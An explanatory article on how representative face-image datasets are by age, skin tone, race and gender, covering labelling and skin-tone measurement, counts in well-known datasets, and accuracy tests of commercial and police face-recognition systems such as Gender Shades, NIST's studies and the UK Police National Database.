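# Demographic representativeness of face-image datasets, and how recruitment can widen it

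## What it means for a face dataset to be representative

A face-image dataset is a collection of photographs or video frames of people's faces, usually with some information attached to each picture. Developers of computer vision use a training set to teach a model and a separate evaluation set only to measure its errors. Many of these datasets contain few people from some groups, including older people and people with dark skin, and systems built on them have made more errors on those groups. One possible remedy is to recruit people differently, for instance by inviting visitors to a public place to take part instead of relying on students. Whether that works depends on what the dataset ought to represent and on how the people in it are counted.

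### What the images are for

Several tasks take a face image as input. Face detection locates a face in a picture. Face verification decides whether two images show the same person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Face identification searches for one face among many stored ones, as when a visa office checks whether an applicant has already applied under another name. Attribute classification predicts a category such as an age band, expression classification predicts an expression such as happy or angry, and gaze estimation predicts where the person is looking.

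A training image is an example for the model to learn from, and its label is the answer the model should produce. For detection, the label is a box around the face; for verification and identification, a number identifying the person; for expression, a word such as "happy"; and for gaze, the point the person was looking at.

Results on one of these tasks do not carry over to the others. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study of 189 algorithms by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), complained that much of the debate about bias in face recognition rested on two studies of gender classifiers, which had not tested face recognition. A classifier assigns a single image to one of a set of built-in categories, whereas a recognition system turns each face into a list of numbers and compares the lists of two faces, usually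 of people who were absent from its training set. The tasks also need different images, so an expression dataset should show people of every group making every expression, and a gaze dataset should show them looking in every direction.

### Representative, balanced, and coverage

In 1979 the statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller identified six uses of "representative sample", including praise with no reasoning behind it. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) used that list to review 108 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021. Sixty-six papers appealed to some idea of coverage, fifteen appealed to the idea of a miniature of the population, and ten asserted without giving reasons that their data were representative.

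A dataset is representative if it has the same group shares as a stated target population. The claim is meaningless unless the population is stated, since a dataset that matches Norway's population will not match Nigeria's. A dataset is balanced if it has equal numbers from each listed group, whatever their share of the population. It has coverage if it has enough people in every group, and every combination of groups, that matters for the use. Each such combination, such as women over 70 with dark skin, is called a cell.

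Suppose a developer wants a door-entry system for a town where 80% of residents have lighter skin and 20% darker, half are women, and 15% are 70 or older. If the developer recruits 1,000 people in those proportions, the dataset is representative of the town but not balanced on skin tone. Because the town's older residents are mostly lighter-skinned, it contains only eight darker-skinned women aged 70 or older. The dataset fails on coverage if the developer has decided that the system needs at least 50 people in each of the eight combinations of skin tone, gender and age group.

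Replacing 300 of the younger lighter-skinned people with 300 younger darker-skinned people gives 500 of each skin tone. The dataset is then balanced on skin tone but no longer representative, and it still has only eight darker-skinned women aged 70 or over. Alternatively, the developer could start again, recruit 50 people for each cell (400 in total), and fill the other 600 places with young men from the nearest university. That dataset would meet the coverage target, but with only 200 women, it would match neither the town's proportion of women nor an even split.

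Coverage is usually the property to want when the concern is that a system will fail for some people. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) describes it, in effect, as having enough data to predict accurately for members of all relevant groups. If each group's share of the population is known, an analyst can also weight a dataset with coverage so that it stands in for a representative one. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a US health survey that did this after deliberately recruiting extra Black, Hispanic and young adult respondents. Weighting cannot make up for missing coverage, because counting eight women more heavily adds no information about other women.

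Each attribute used to divide a dataset multiplies the number of groups. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes FHIBE, a dataset built for testing fairness, with 10,318 images of 1,981 people. Dividing it by age group, pronoun, skin type and ancestry (by 20 subregions of the world) gives 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each. Any claim of coverage therefore needs a list of the groups it refers to.

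### Two kinds of error, and what an average hides

A verification system gives each pair of images a similarity score and accepts them as the same person if the score is at or above a threshold set by its operator. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that the system accepts, and each such error may let a stranger in. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it rejects, and each of these errors makes the rightful user try again. Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common. Other tasks have simpler measures, such as the share of wrong answers for a classifier or the angle between the predicted and true directions for gaze.

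A system's overall error rate depends on the make-up of the evaluation set and can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a system wrongly rejects 1% of same-person pairs from group A and 10% from group B. On a set of 900 pairs from A and 100 from B, it would make 19 errors, an overall rate of 1.9%, which is close to the rate for A. On a set of 500 pairs from each group, the same system would have an overall rate of 5.5%. The tenfold difference between the groups is visible only when their rates are reported separately.

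The choice of threshold can also hide a gap between groups. Most systems in use apply one fixed threshold to everybody. Grother and colleagues criticise academic studies that instead adjust the threshold for each group to reach a chosen false match rate and then compare only false non-matches, which hides any difference in false matches. They recommend reporting both rates for each group at the one threshold. The later tables on NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page, which covers its continuing tests, follow that rule for false matches. The testers set each algorithm's threshold so that three in 100,000 pairs of different people match overall, then list the best and worst rates among groups defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes.

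The two errors also tend to have different causes. NIST links false non-matches largely to poor photography, such as underexposed dark skin or a camera at the wrong height for a very tall person. False match rates differ between groups even in good pictures, when one group's scores are higher than another's. One possible reason is that the training set has too few people from that group. Recruiting more varied people might help with that, but it will do little about poor photography.

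### Who decides which group a person belongs to

Every count and every group error rate rests on labels for the people in the pictures, and there are three main ways to get them. The people can describe themselves. Annotators can look at the pictures and guess. Or a classifier can produce the guesses automatically. (A few studies take gender from image captions, but captions seldom mention skin tone.)

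Self-report is the best source for age, gender identity and ancestry, which a photograph cannot reliably show, but it requires contact with the person. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023) notes that datasets with self-reported labels are expensive to collect and tend to contain tidy pictures unlike those a system will process in use.

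Annotators record how a person looks to them, which is worth studying because other people's perceptions affect how someone is treated, but is different from ancestry. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, makes this point about race labels in widely used face datasets. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) measured how far such labels agree. They trained a race classifier on each of four datasets that use the categories Black, White, Asian and Indian, then ran it on the others. The classifier trained on BFW agreed with BFW's own labels 90% of the time, but with FairFace's only 64%. Unfamiliar faces, rather than different labelling rules, could have caused the drop, so they also trained classifiers on separate thirds of a single dataset. Those mostly agreed with one another slightly more than classifiers from different datasets did, despite having much less training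 data. This small difference suggests that annotators applied the same categories differently.

In their last experiment, on photographs of eight ethnic groups, the four classifiers agreed almost perfectly about Koreans (0.96 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance) and Icelanders (0.94), much less about Ethiopians (0.58) and Filipinos (0.47), and least about the Baloch of western South Asia (0.35). Each group had fewer than 50 photographs, so the exact values are uncertain. Still, a dataset could reach its target for "Asian" faces with hardly any Filipinos in it.

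Classifiers can label millions of images, but they reproduce the judgments of the people who annotated their training data. Their errors also distort the counts of small groups in a predictable way. If 50 of 1,000 people belong to a group, and a classifier is right 90% of the time for members and non-members alike, it finds 45 of the 50 and wrongly adds 95 of the other 950. Its total of 140 is nearly three times the true number. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, designed a statistical test for auditing face datasets that accounts for such errors. Audits that skip this correction can make a scarce group look well represented.

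### Measuring skin tone

Skin tone looks like an easier target than race, because it is a physical property. In practice the answer depends heavily on the instrument.

Dermatologists devised the six-type Fitzpatrick scale to predict how skin would respond to ultraviolet treatment, based on a person's skin, hair, eyes and history of sunburn. It began with four types, and the two darkest were added later to include people of Asian, Indian and African heritage. Lafargue and colleagues had three non-experts apply the scale to faces, and the raters agreed so rarely on types III and IV that the researchers merged them. The Monk scale, by the sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten colour swatches and is meant to describe visible tone across a wider range.

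In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) checked the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales against a colorimeter, a handheld device that lights a small patch of skin in a standard way and measures its colour. About 1,750 volunteers rated their own skin. Their measured lightness ranged from roughly 30 to 70 units, and one Fitzpatrick step corresponded to 14.7 units, compared with 7.4 for one Monk step. The Fitzpatrick scale is therefore coarse, and two datasets with the same Fitzpatrick counts can differ a good deal in actual skin tone.

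Annotators also disagree when they use the finer scale. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) had additional annotators label 1,000 people on the Monk scale. Exact agreement was 38.8%, and agreement to within one step was 88%. Matias and colleagues reasonably regard that as good for such a task, but a count of people "at Monk 7 or darker" will still vary with the annotator, because many people near the boundary could be placed on either side.

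Some researchers try to avoid human judgement by computing tone from the pixels. The usual measure is the individual typology angle, or ITA:

$$\mathrm{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^*-50}{b^*}\right)\times\frac{180}{\pi}$$

Here $L^*$ is lightness and $b^*$ is the position between blue and yellow. Higher angles mean lighter skin. *True to Tone?* (2026) gives the standard cut-offs: above 55° is class I, 41° to 55° class II, 28° to 41° class III, 10° to 28° class IV, −30° to 10° class V, and below −30° class VI. The formula ignores the red-green component of colour, but its sensitivity to lighting is a worse problem. A face with $L^*$ of 65 and $b^*$ of 18 has an angle of about 40°, which is class III. If a darker exposure lowers $L^*$ by 21.7 and leaves $b^*$ unchanged, the angle falls to about −20°, which is class V.

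That figure comes from real photographs. In a second experiment, Cook and colleagues used pictures of eight people taken on the same day with three cameras, and one camera's images were on average 21.7 units darker than another's. *CAMEO* (2026), a project on diagnosing skin conditions, stopped using ITA after its developers found that shadows, hair or the lesions themselves had put many images in the "dark" bin.

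The camera affected human raters much less, with the same 21.7-unit difference moving their ratings by the equivalent of only two to four units. But the subjects' race did affect their ratings. At equal measured lightness, raters from all four ethnic groups in the study placed subjects who identified as White about two steps lighter on the Monk scale than subjects who identified as Black. The study used only eight faces. The laboratory was also promoting its own skin-tone scale, but the effect was about as large on that scale. This effect is a reason for caution about treating agreement among raters as a sign of accuracy. Annotators in *Skin Deep* (2023) agreed more when they saw a whole face than when they saw a patch of skin, possibly because a face gives everyone the same racial cue.

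Measuring skin directly avoids most of these problems. In *A Skin Tone Annotated Face Image Dataset for Studying Demographic Variability*, Busch, Kibler and colleagues take colorimeter readings at five points on each volunteer's face and hands. But this requires volunteers to attend in person, and a campus studio draws mostly students and local people.

Skin tone and ancestry also need separate counts. *FACET* (2023), which introduced an evaluation set with Monk skin tone labels, warns against using perceived skin tone as a proxy for race or ethnicity. Xiang and colleagues found much larger performance gaps between groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry than between groups defined by either alone. Similarly, recruiting more people over 60 widens a dataset's age coverage but may leave its coverage of ancestry and skin tone unchanged.

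### Where the images come from

The way a team gathers its images largely settles which of these labels it can have. There are five common routes:

- Laboratory volunteers come to a studio, where researchers control the light and can measure skin directly.
- Web scraping copies existing pictures from the internet, usually without the subjects' knowledge, and leaves group labels to guesswork.
- Paid contributors send in pictures of themselves for a fee and can describe themselves on a form.
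- Walk-up recruitment invites whoever passes a public place, such as a museum, to take part on the spot.
- Games produce the images through play, and often the labels too, as when a player has to pull a surprised face to score.

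## Counts of who is in the datasets, and why some groups are missing

Web scraping produced most of the best-known face datasets, usually without any record of the people beyond their names. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a long-standing test of face recognition, consists of photographs from online news. MS-Celeb-1M, with 10 million images, and VGGFace2, with 3.3 million, are the two most widely used training sets for recognition. Both were collected by searching for listed celebrities, according to the survey *Racial Bias within Face Recognition* (Yucer, Tektas and colleagues, 2024).

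### Recognition and detection sets

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) classified the people in two test sets by skin type, using the Fitzpatrick scale. People with lighter skin (types I to III) made up 79.6% of subjects in IJB-A, a US government benchmark for face recognition, and 86.2% in Adience, a set of Flickr photographs for testing age and gender classifiers. The paper is better known for the error rates it found in commercial gender classifiers, but its counts alone suggest that a product could score well on the standard tests while failing many people with dark skin.

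In *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) compared the racial make-up of a wider range of datasets. They used published race labels where these existed and otherwise labelled 3,000 random faces from each dataset. Most datasets leaned heavily towards White faces, especially those of celebrities or politicians. Gender was much closer to even, with men making up 40% to 60% of most datasets.

Newer audits of datasets still in use have similar results. For *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026), one annotator labelled the perceived ethnicity and sex of the faces in 16,256 images from WIDER FACE, a standard face-detection benchmark, and about 71% were labelled White. Matias and colleagues trained a classifier to predict Monk skin tones and ran it on CelebA, VGGFace2, FairFace, FACET and other datasets. Tones 6 to 10, the darker half of the scale, did not have a significant share in any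 of them, though FairFace and FACET did better than the rest on the middle tones, 3 to 5. The classifier is too inexact to support a figure for any single tone, because on FACET it matched the human label 27% of the time and came within one step 70% of the time. If its mistakes lean towards lighter tones, it also understates the share of darker ones. The broad finding is believable mainly because hand counts of other datasets agree with it.

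Some scraped datasets are no longer publicly available. Microsoft took MS-Celeb-1M offline in 2019. Diversity in Faces, a set of a million Flickr faces annotated with skin tone and facial measurements, is also not public, which Yucer and colleagues attribute to privacy and consent concerns. They also report that evidence of bias has forced companies and academics to withdraw products, algorithms and datasets. Withdrawing a dataset stops new downloads but does not remove existing copies or models already trained on them. It also makes the original counts harder to check.

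### Expression and gaze sets

AffectNet, one of the largest public datasets for expression recognition, came from internet searches and has no demographic labels. *Biased Heritage* (2025) reports a count of AffectNet's 282,853 training images by race and gender, using labels from a classifier trained on FairFace. The last column of the table gives the number of images labelled as disgust, the rarest expression in the set.

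| Apparent race | Images | Share | Of which disgust |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 192,528 | 68.1% | 2,558 |
| Latino or Hispanic | 25,570 | 9.0% | 334 |
| Black | 20,506 | 7.2% | 285 |
| Middle Eastern | 18,444 | 6.5% | 328 |
| East Asian | 16,464 | 5.8% | 173 |
| Indian | 5,337 | 1.9% | 61 |
| Southeast Asian | 4,004 | 1.4% | 48 |

Only 48 of the more than 250,000 images thus show a Southeast Asian face expressing disgust. The images are split almost evenly by gender overall (142,931 female and 139,922 male), but not within each expression. Men account for 72% of the angry faces and women for 60% of the happy ones. *Biased Heritage* calls this stereotypical bias, as opposed to representational bias, where a group is scarce throughout the dataset. A model trained on such data could learn to treat a male face as a sign of anger, a risk that the overall counts of men and women don't show.

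The table's counts for the smaller groups are rough. Kärkkäinen and Joo tested their classifier on photographs from new sources, and it identified the right race for 93% of White faces, 38% of Southeast Asian faces and 25% of Latino faces. If it did no better on AffectNet, many Latino faces are counted under other groups. White faces are very probably still the majority, but the ranking of the smaller groups could easily be wrong.

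*TrustSkin* (Cabanas, Pedro and Mery, 2025) removed greyscale images from AffectNet, isolated the skin in each remaining face and sorted the faces by lightness and hue. Only 52 of the 2,864 test images, about 2%, fell in the dark group. That group is narrow. Its main criterion was a lightness below 37, whereas the volunteers whom Cook and colleagues measured with a colorimeter ranged from roughly 30 to 70. A further rule added some brown-toned skin above the cut-off. The 2% therefore describes the darkest faces, and does not conflict with a count in which 7% of faces are Black.

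AffectNet may be an extreme case. *Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor, 2025) compared it with ExpW, Fer2013 and RAF-DB, three other expression datasets scraped from the web. All four were significantly skewed, most of all by race. AffectNet was the most skewed overall and Fer2013 the least.

*Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (2026) adds ethnicity and gender labels to Gaze360 and GazeCapture, two commonly used gaze-estimation datasets. Its analysis leaves out images whose ethnicity the annotators marked "Unsure". This is reasonable for comparing errors between groups, but it can distort a count, because the faces that annotators find hard to classify are unlikely to be spread evenly across groups.

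### Pulse-from-video sets

Remote photoplethysmography estimates heart rate from video, using the slight colour changes in the face as blood pulses through the skin. Melanin absorbs some of the light that carries this signal, so skin tone directly affects the measurement. The datasets are very small by computer vision standards because each volunteer has to be filmed while wearing a pulse sensor.

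Bondarenko, Menon and Elgendi (2025), in *Demographic bias in public remote photoplethysmography datasets*, reviewed 100 studies that used such datasets. UBFC-rPPG, with 42 people, appeared most often, in 26% of the studies. PURE, with 10 people, appeared in 17%, and COHFACE, with 40, in 11%. All three consist mostly of White volunteers, and only 25 of their 92 people are women. Another popular dataset, VIPL-HR, has 107 people, most of them Asian and 79 of them men. UBFC-Phys, by contrast, has 46 women and 10 men.

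Across the datasets, the median share of White participants was close to 45%, while the median for Black and Latino participants together was below 25%, a difference that was only marginally significant (p = 0.05). Skin tone is harder to determine because many datasets report only a word such as "White" or "Asian". Bondarenko and colleagues translated these words into ranges on the Monk scale, such as 1 to 3 for White and 3 to 6 for Asian, and assigned all ten tones to any dataset described as having "varying skin tones". They call the mapping illustrative and warn that it may overstate lighter tones. As a check, two of them rated people from PURE by eye and never differed by more than one step. But one of them gave everybody the same score, so the agreement mostly shows that the people in PURE have similar skin tones.

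BP4D+, a more varied dataset of 140 people that includes Black, Hispanic and Asian participants, appeared in fewer than 5% of the studies. The shortage of people with dark skin in this field's published work therefore comes partly from which datasets researchers chose.

### A balanced set with thin cells

FairFace was an attempt to fix the racial skew of scraped data. Kärkkäinen and Joo started from a collection of 100 million Flickr photographs and videos that Yahoo had released for research. They detected and labelled a random sample of 7,125 faces, used these to estimate the racial make-up of each country's pictures, and then changed how many images they took from each country so that White faces would not dominate. Once they had enough White faces, they stopped sampling from the United States and Europe. Three paid annotators judged the race, gender and age group of each face. If all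 three disagreed, three others judged it, and the researchers dropped the face if they disagreed too. A model trained on the first round of labels then flagged doubtful cases for checking by hand. The finished dataset has 108,501 images across seven race groups of broadly similar size.

*Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (Krug and Stober, 2025) counts the 86,744 images in FairFace's training set by race, age band and gender combined. Seven races, nine age bands and two genders make 126 groups, which would have about 688 images each if the set were balanced. The actual counts range from 22 images of Middle Eastern women over 70 to 2,972 of White women aged 20 to 29. Age accounts for much of the spread. There are 25,598 images of people in their twenties but only 842 of people over 70, an average of about 60 for each of the 14 groups in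 the oldest band.

The sampling method explains how this happened. Kärkkäinen and Joo adjusted the number of pictures per country to even out race, but had no similar way to find older people. Krug and Stober capped every cell at 640 images to reduce the imbalance, but this only shrank the large cells. When they took up to 128 images from each cell and held back a tenth for validation, Middle Eastern women over 70 had about two validation images.

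FairFace is also balanced only across the groups on its list, which began with the US census categories. Kärkkäinen and Joo found very few Native Americans, Hawaiians or Pacific Islanders, and dropped those categories. WIDER-FAIR's annotator could mark a face "Other", for instance for a Native American, or "Undetermined", and the dataset excluded any image containing such a face. Both decisions are understandable, since a handful of images can't support conclusions, but they leave people in those groups out of the statistics as well as the data.

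### How people go missing

The range of people in a face-recognition dataset first narrows when its builders choose a list of names. They often take celebrities from Freebase, a public database of facts about well-known people and things, and keep those the media mention most. Yucer and colleagues argue that this ranking favours Western subjects, particularly Europeans and Americans. Kärkkäinen and Joo point out that politicians may also be older than most people and actors better looking, and that professionals take most of their pictures. Searching for a description such as "Asian boy" instead of a name may return stereotypical faces.

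Datasets that don't rely on famous people still underrepresent some groups, because access to technology varies between and within countries and some populations post far fewer photographs. For example, FairFace began with a random sample of a huge photo collection, but still had to stop taking pictures from the United States and Europe to keep White faces from dominating. It also used only pictures under two types of open licence, which restricted it to photographers who had chosen those licences.

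Face-detection software then filters out photographs in which it finds no face. Yucer and colleagues describe a test of five face detectors in which three were more likely to miss faces with Fitzpatrick type IV skin. Moussi and colleagues trained a detector on WIDER-FAIR, and it detected a noticeably smaller share of Black faces than of other faces. Such losses are probably a minor cause of the shortfalls. Suppose a scrape collects 900 faces from one group and 100 from another, and the detector finds 95% of the first but only 85% of the second. The smaller group's share falls from 10% to 9%. A detector would have to perform far worse than this on dark-skinned faces to turn a representative scrape into a dataset with only 2% dark-skinned faces.

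Cameras and lighting can also leave some groups underrepresented when a dataset builder discards poor pictures. Yucer and colleagues cite a check of MORPH, a set of photographs from public records, against the international standard for passport photographs. About 57% of the pictures of White people passed, compared with about 48% of those of African Americans, and the main difference was brightness. Camera position can matter too. In one dataset for measuring racial bias, the African celebrities are mostly footballers photographed side-on during matches, while the White celebrities usually face the camera.

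Laboratory datasets don't take images from the web, but their volunteers are mostly students and local people, as in the pulse datasets. European laboratories made the three pulse datasets whose volunteers are mostly White, and a Chinese laboratory made VIPL-HR. Several are named after universities, and some have the age range expected on a campus. The 15 volunteers in BUAA-MIHR, from Beihang University in Beijing, were between 18 and 30, and those in UBFC-Phys were between 19 and 38. Other datasets report ages up to 66 or 68, but a single older volunteer can extend the range, so it is little evidence of how well a dataset covers older people.

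Lastly, some people do not want to give a face image. Scraping hides this because nobody asks them. Yucer and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on large image datasets, note that even an open licence on a photograph does not amount to consent from the person in it. Where researchers do ask, people who decline leave no image, so only a log of invitations could show whether some groups refuse more often. There are reasons to expect that minorities do. Yucer and colleagues note reports of governments using face recognition for racial profiling, and argue that any erosion of privacy is likely to fall hardest on minorities. How much refusal contributes to the shortfalls is unknown.

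### Allowing for mistakes in automatic labels

The error-aware audit by Lafargue and colleagues comes in two versions. The simpler one asks whether a group's share of a dataset matches a target, such as its share of the world's population. It runs as follows:

1. People label a portion of the images by hand, and a classifier labels the rest.
2. The auditors measure the classifier's accuracy, A, on hand-labelled images it did not learn from.
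3. They replace a random fraction, 1 − A, of the automatic labels with labels drawn at random from the target distribution.
4. They run three standard statistical tests for a difference between the dataset and the target.
5. They repeat the random replacement many times, take the median result for each test, and declare a mismatch if at least two of the three tests find one.

The third step gives the dataset the benefit of the doubt. If the labelled share is q and the target share is t, the share after replacement is on average

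$$Aq + (1-A)t,$$

so the gap between dataset and target shrinks from q − t to A(q − t). For example, with a target of 10%, a labelled share of 4% and an accuracy of 80%, the test sees a share of 5.2%. The less accurate the classifier, the larger the shortfall has to be before the audit reports it.

Over 135 comparisons with a target, the audit accepted the dataset as matching 20 times with the adjustment and six times without it. A second type of test checks whether two groups, such as men and women, have the same mix of ages or skin types. The adjustment changed 88 of 126 results on this test, 84 of them toward acceptance. Lafargue and colleagues admit that the second test accepts too readily, and say they would rather miss some problems than discourage users with false alarms. An auditor worried mainly about groups missing from a dataset might reasonably prefer the false alarms.

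The audit still found large differences. In a sample of 1,500 images from CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity pictures, the share of people aged 40 to 59 matched their share of the world's population, but the shares for most other age bands did not. About 73% of the women appeared to be in their twenties, compared with 36% of the men. The other set consisted of computer-generated faces, and its makers had designed it to have nearly equal numbers of White, Black, Asian and Hispanic people. Men in it were 1.41 times as likely as women to have the darkest skin type.

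The adjustment guards against false alarms, but it does not recover the true number of people in a group, and so it does not undo the overcounting of small groups. That needs a different calculation. If a classifier recognises a fraction s of a group's members and correctly rejects a fraction c of everyone else, an observed share q corresponds to a true share of

$$p = \frac{q - (1-c)}{s + c - 1}.$$

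If s and c are both 90%, an observed share of 14% corresponds to a true share of 5%. But the values of s and c must hold for the images being counted, and they can vary a great deal. Kärkkäinen and Joo's classifier recognised 51% of Southeast Asian faces in pictures of protests but only 15% in news photographs. It is therefore hard to correct the counts reliably without some hand-labelled images from the dataset under audit.

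### What a count cannot settle

Even an exact count does not show that a system makes errors on a group because the data has too few examples of it. In the test of five face detectors, type I skin was the rarest in the data, at 4.0%, while type IV made up 8.4%. Yet type IV was the one that three of the detectors were more likely to miss, so the number of examples alone does not explain those misses.

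Groups with few pictures also tend to have other problems in their data, which may include darker or more side-on pictures, as with MORPH and the footballers. A system could then fail on such a group because of the photography, and two datasets with identical counts could produce different errors. Separating the effect of the number of pictures from that of the photography requires an experiment that changes only how many people from a group are in the training set.

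## Tests of finished systems, and people harmed by their errors

Most companies that sell face analysis or face recognition keep their training sets private. An outside tester can still run the software on pictures of people from known groups and count its mistakes. Such tests measure gaps in accuracy between groups well but cannot explain them, because two systems with the same gap may have learned from pictures of very different people.

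### Gender Shades and its re-test

Gender Shades, by Buolamwini and Gebru, focused attention on the problem in 2018. Existing test sets had too few darker-skinned faces for their purpose, so they built a new one from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They labelled each person's gender from names, titles and appearance. Annotators assigned Fitzpatrick skin types, and a dermatologist decided the final labels. Darker-skinned women (types IV to VI) made up 21% of the set, or about 270 people.

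"Gender Shades" reports a spring 2017 test in which every photograph in its benchmark was sent to the gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The paper counted an error whenever a service returned the wrong gender, without setting a confidence threshold. Microsoft mislabelled 20.8% of darker-skinned women, Face++ 34.5% and IBM 34.7%. None of the three mislabelled more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. IBM also mislabelled 12.0% of darker-skinned men and 7.1% of lighter-skinned women, and Microsoft 6.0% and 1.7%. Face++, by contrast, mislabelled fewer than 1% of darker-skinned men and a larger share of lighter-skinned women, so dark skin alone did not explain its errors.

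Poor photography could also have explained the gaps, since the European parliaments' pictures were generally sharper than the African ones. But Buolamwini and Gebru still found the gaps when they separately analysed South Africa's pictures, which were of comparable resolution and covered the widest range of skin types.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the same set of parliamentarians in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

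| Service | Darker-skinned women mislabelled, 2017 | Darker-skinned women mislabelled, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

IBM, Face++ and Microsoft all released new versions of their systems within seven months of the first study. Their overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, and error fell most for darker-skinned women. Overall error was 8.66% for Amazon's system and 6.60% for Kairos's.

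Microsoft attributed its progress to larger and revised training sets, new data collection focused on skin tone, gender and age, and a better classifier. IBM said that its newer service used different training data and different recognition methods. Better data may well have helped, but both companies changed the data and the model together, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. The test had also become well known, so a company could have raised its score by tuning its system to similar pictures without doing as well on others.

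Amazon and Kairos are a weak comparison group because Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 figures for either, so they could not measure how much an unnamed company improved over the same period. The two companies' high error rates do suggest that the industry as a whole had not solved the problem by August 2018, which makes it more likely that publicity pushed the named companies to act.

### What NIST measures in face recognition

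In its 2019 study of recognition algorithms, NIST found that false match rates at a fixed threshold often differed between groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred. False non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In good-quality application photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans.

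The study also tested searches of one face against many, using 1.6 million US mugshots from an FBI collection. In these searches, NIST found higher false positive rates for African American women, though not with every algorithm. The most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. In one-to-one matching, some algorithms developed in Asian countries did not have the usual large gap between Asian and White faces. Grother saw this as an encouraging sign that more diverse training data might help. The result is suggestive, because a developer in China probably has more Chinese faces available, but NIST had not examined the developers' training data.

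NIST still tests new algorithms, and it last updated its demographic tables in March 2025. To measure false matches, NIST compares high-quality portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. These pairs are harder to tell apart than random ones, since software seldom confuses a young man with an old woman. The tables give each algorithm's best and worst group rates. They also give the ratio of its false match rates for East Africans, East Asians and South Asians to its rate for Eastern Europeans, and of its rate for people over 65 to its rate for those aged 20 to 35. Each ratio is an average over several groups, so a modest ratio can hide a high rate in one group, which the worst group rate shows better.

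NIST measures false non-matches by comparing medium-quality photographs from airport immigration desks with good portraits, at a threshold where one in 100,000 pairs of different people match. A difference between groups on this test could come from the camera at the desk. NIST attributes false matches mainly to anatomical similarity between faces. A shortage of training images could still be a cause, since a model trained on few faces from a group may not have learned to tell them apart.

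A small gap in one-to-one matching can become a serious one in a search of a large database. If software compares a face with N stored faces one by one, each comparison is another chance of a mistake. In a note on one-to-many search, NIST gives the standard formula for the false positive identification rate (FPIR), the chance that a search for somebody who is not in the database still returns a match:

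$$\mathrm{FPIR} = 1 - (1 - \mathrm{FMR})^N$$

Suppose the false match rate (FMR) for one pair of faces is one in ten million for group A and one in a million for group B, and each person is searched against a database of their own group. With 100,000 stored faces, 1% of searches for people from A and 9.5% of searches for people from B produce a false match. With a million faces, these rise to 9.5% and 63%. The operator would have to raise the match threshold long before the database grew that large, and would then miss more true matches in both groups. This calculation assumes independent comparisons, which a significant minority of search algorithms do not use, so those algorithms have to be tested directly.

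### The UK police database

The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which specialises in measurement, has directly tested the software that British police use. Its main test concerns the Police National Database. Police search the database about 25,000 times a month, comparing pictures from CCTV, phones and doorbells with roughly 19 million photographs of people in custody, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the results.

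The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, which gives each possible match a score between 0 and 1. The testers used photographs of 401 consenting people from the Police Cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. They mixed these with about 180,000 custody photographs, roughly 30,000 from each of six groups (Asian, Black and White women and men). They then ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

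With no threshold, the right person ranked first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold, every search for an absent person also returns somebody, so the rates at a threshold matter more. The table shows false positives (searches for an absent person that returned a match) and correct matches (searches that found the person). At a threshold of 0.90, there were no false positives.

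| Group | False positives at 0.80 | Correct matches at 0.80 | Correct matches at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 99.0% | 91.9% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 98.9% | 83.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 98.8% | 90.5% |
| Aged 12 to 20 | 3.3% | 97.9% | 90.1% |
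| Aged 21 to 29 | 5.2% | 99.3% | 92.1% |
| Aged 30 to 41 | 2.2% | 99.4% | 93.9% |
| Aged 42 to 76 | 0.1% | 99.3% | 91.4% |

Black women had by far the most false positives, and a single figure for all Black people (5.5%) would have hidden how rare they were among Black men. People over 42 had almost no false positives. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* lists older people among those with higher error rates, but NPL found the opposite for false positives and no statistically significant age differences in correct matches.

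The ratio between two groups' false-positive rates is a poor summary of these results because it depends on the threshold, which the operator chooses. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black people was about 140 times the rate for White people, which was 0.04%. That ratio is also imprecise, because the standard error of the 0.04% is as large as the figure itself, as it would be if only one White person had any false positives. At 0.70, the rates were 51.0% for Black people and 11.6% for White people, a ratio of only 4.4 but a much larger gap.

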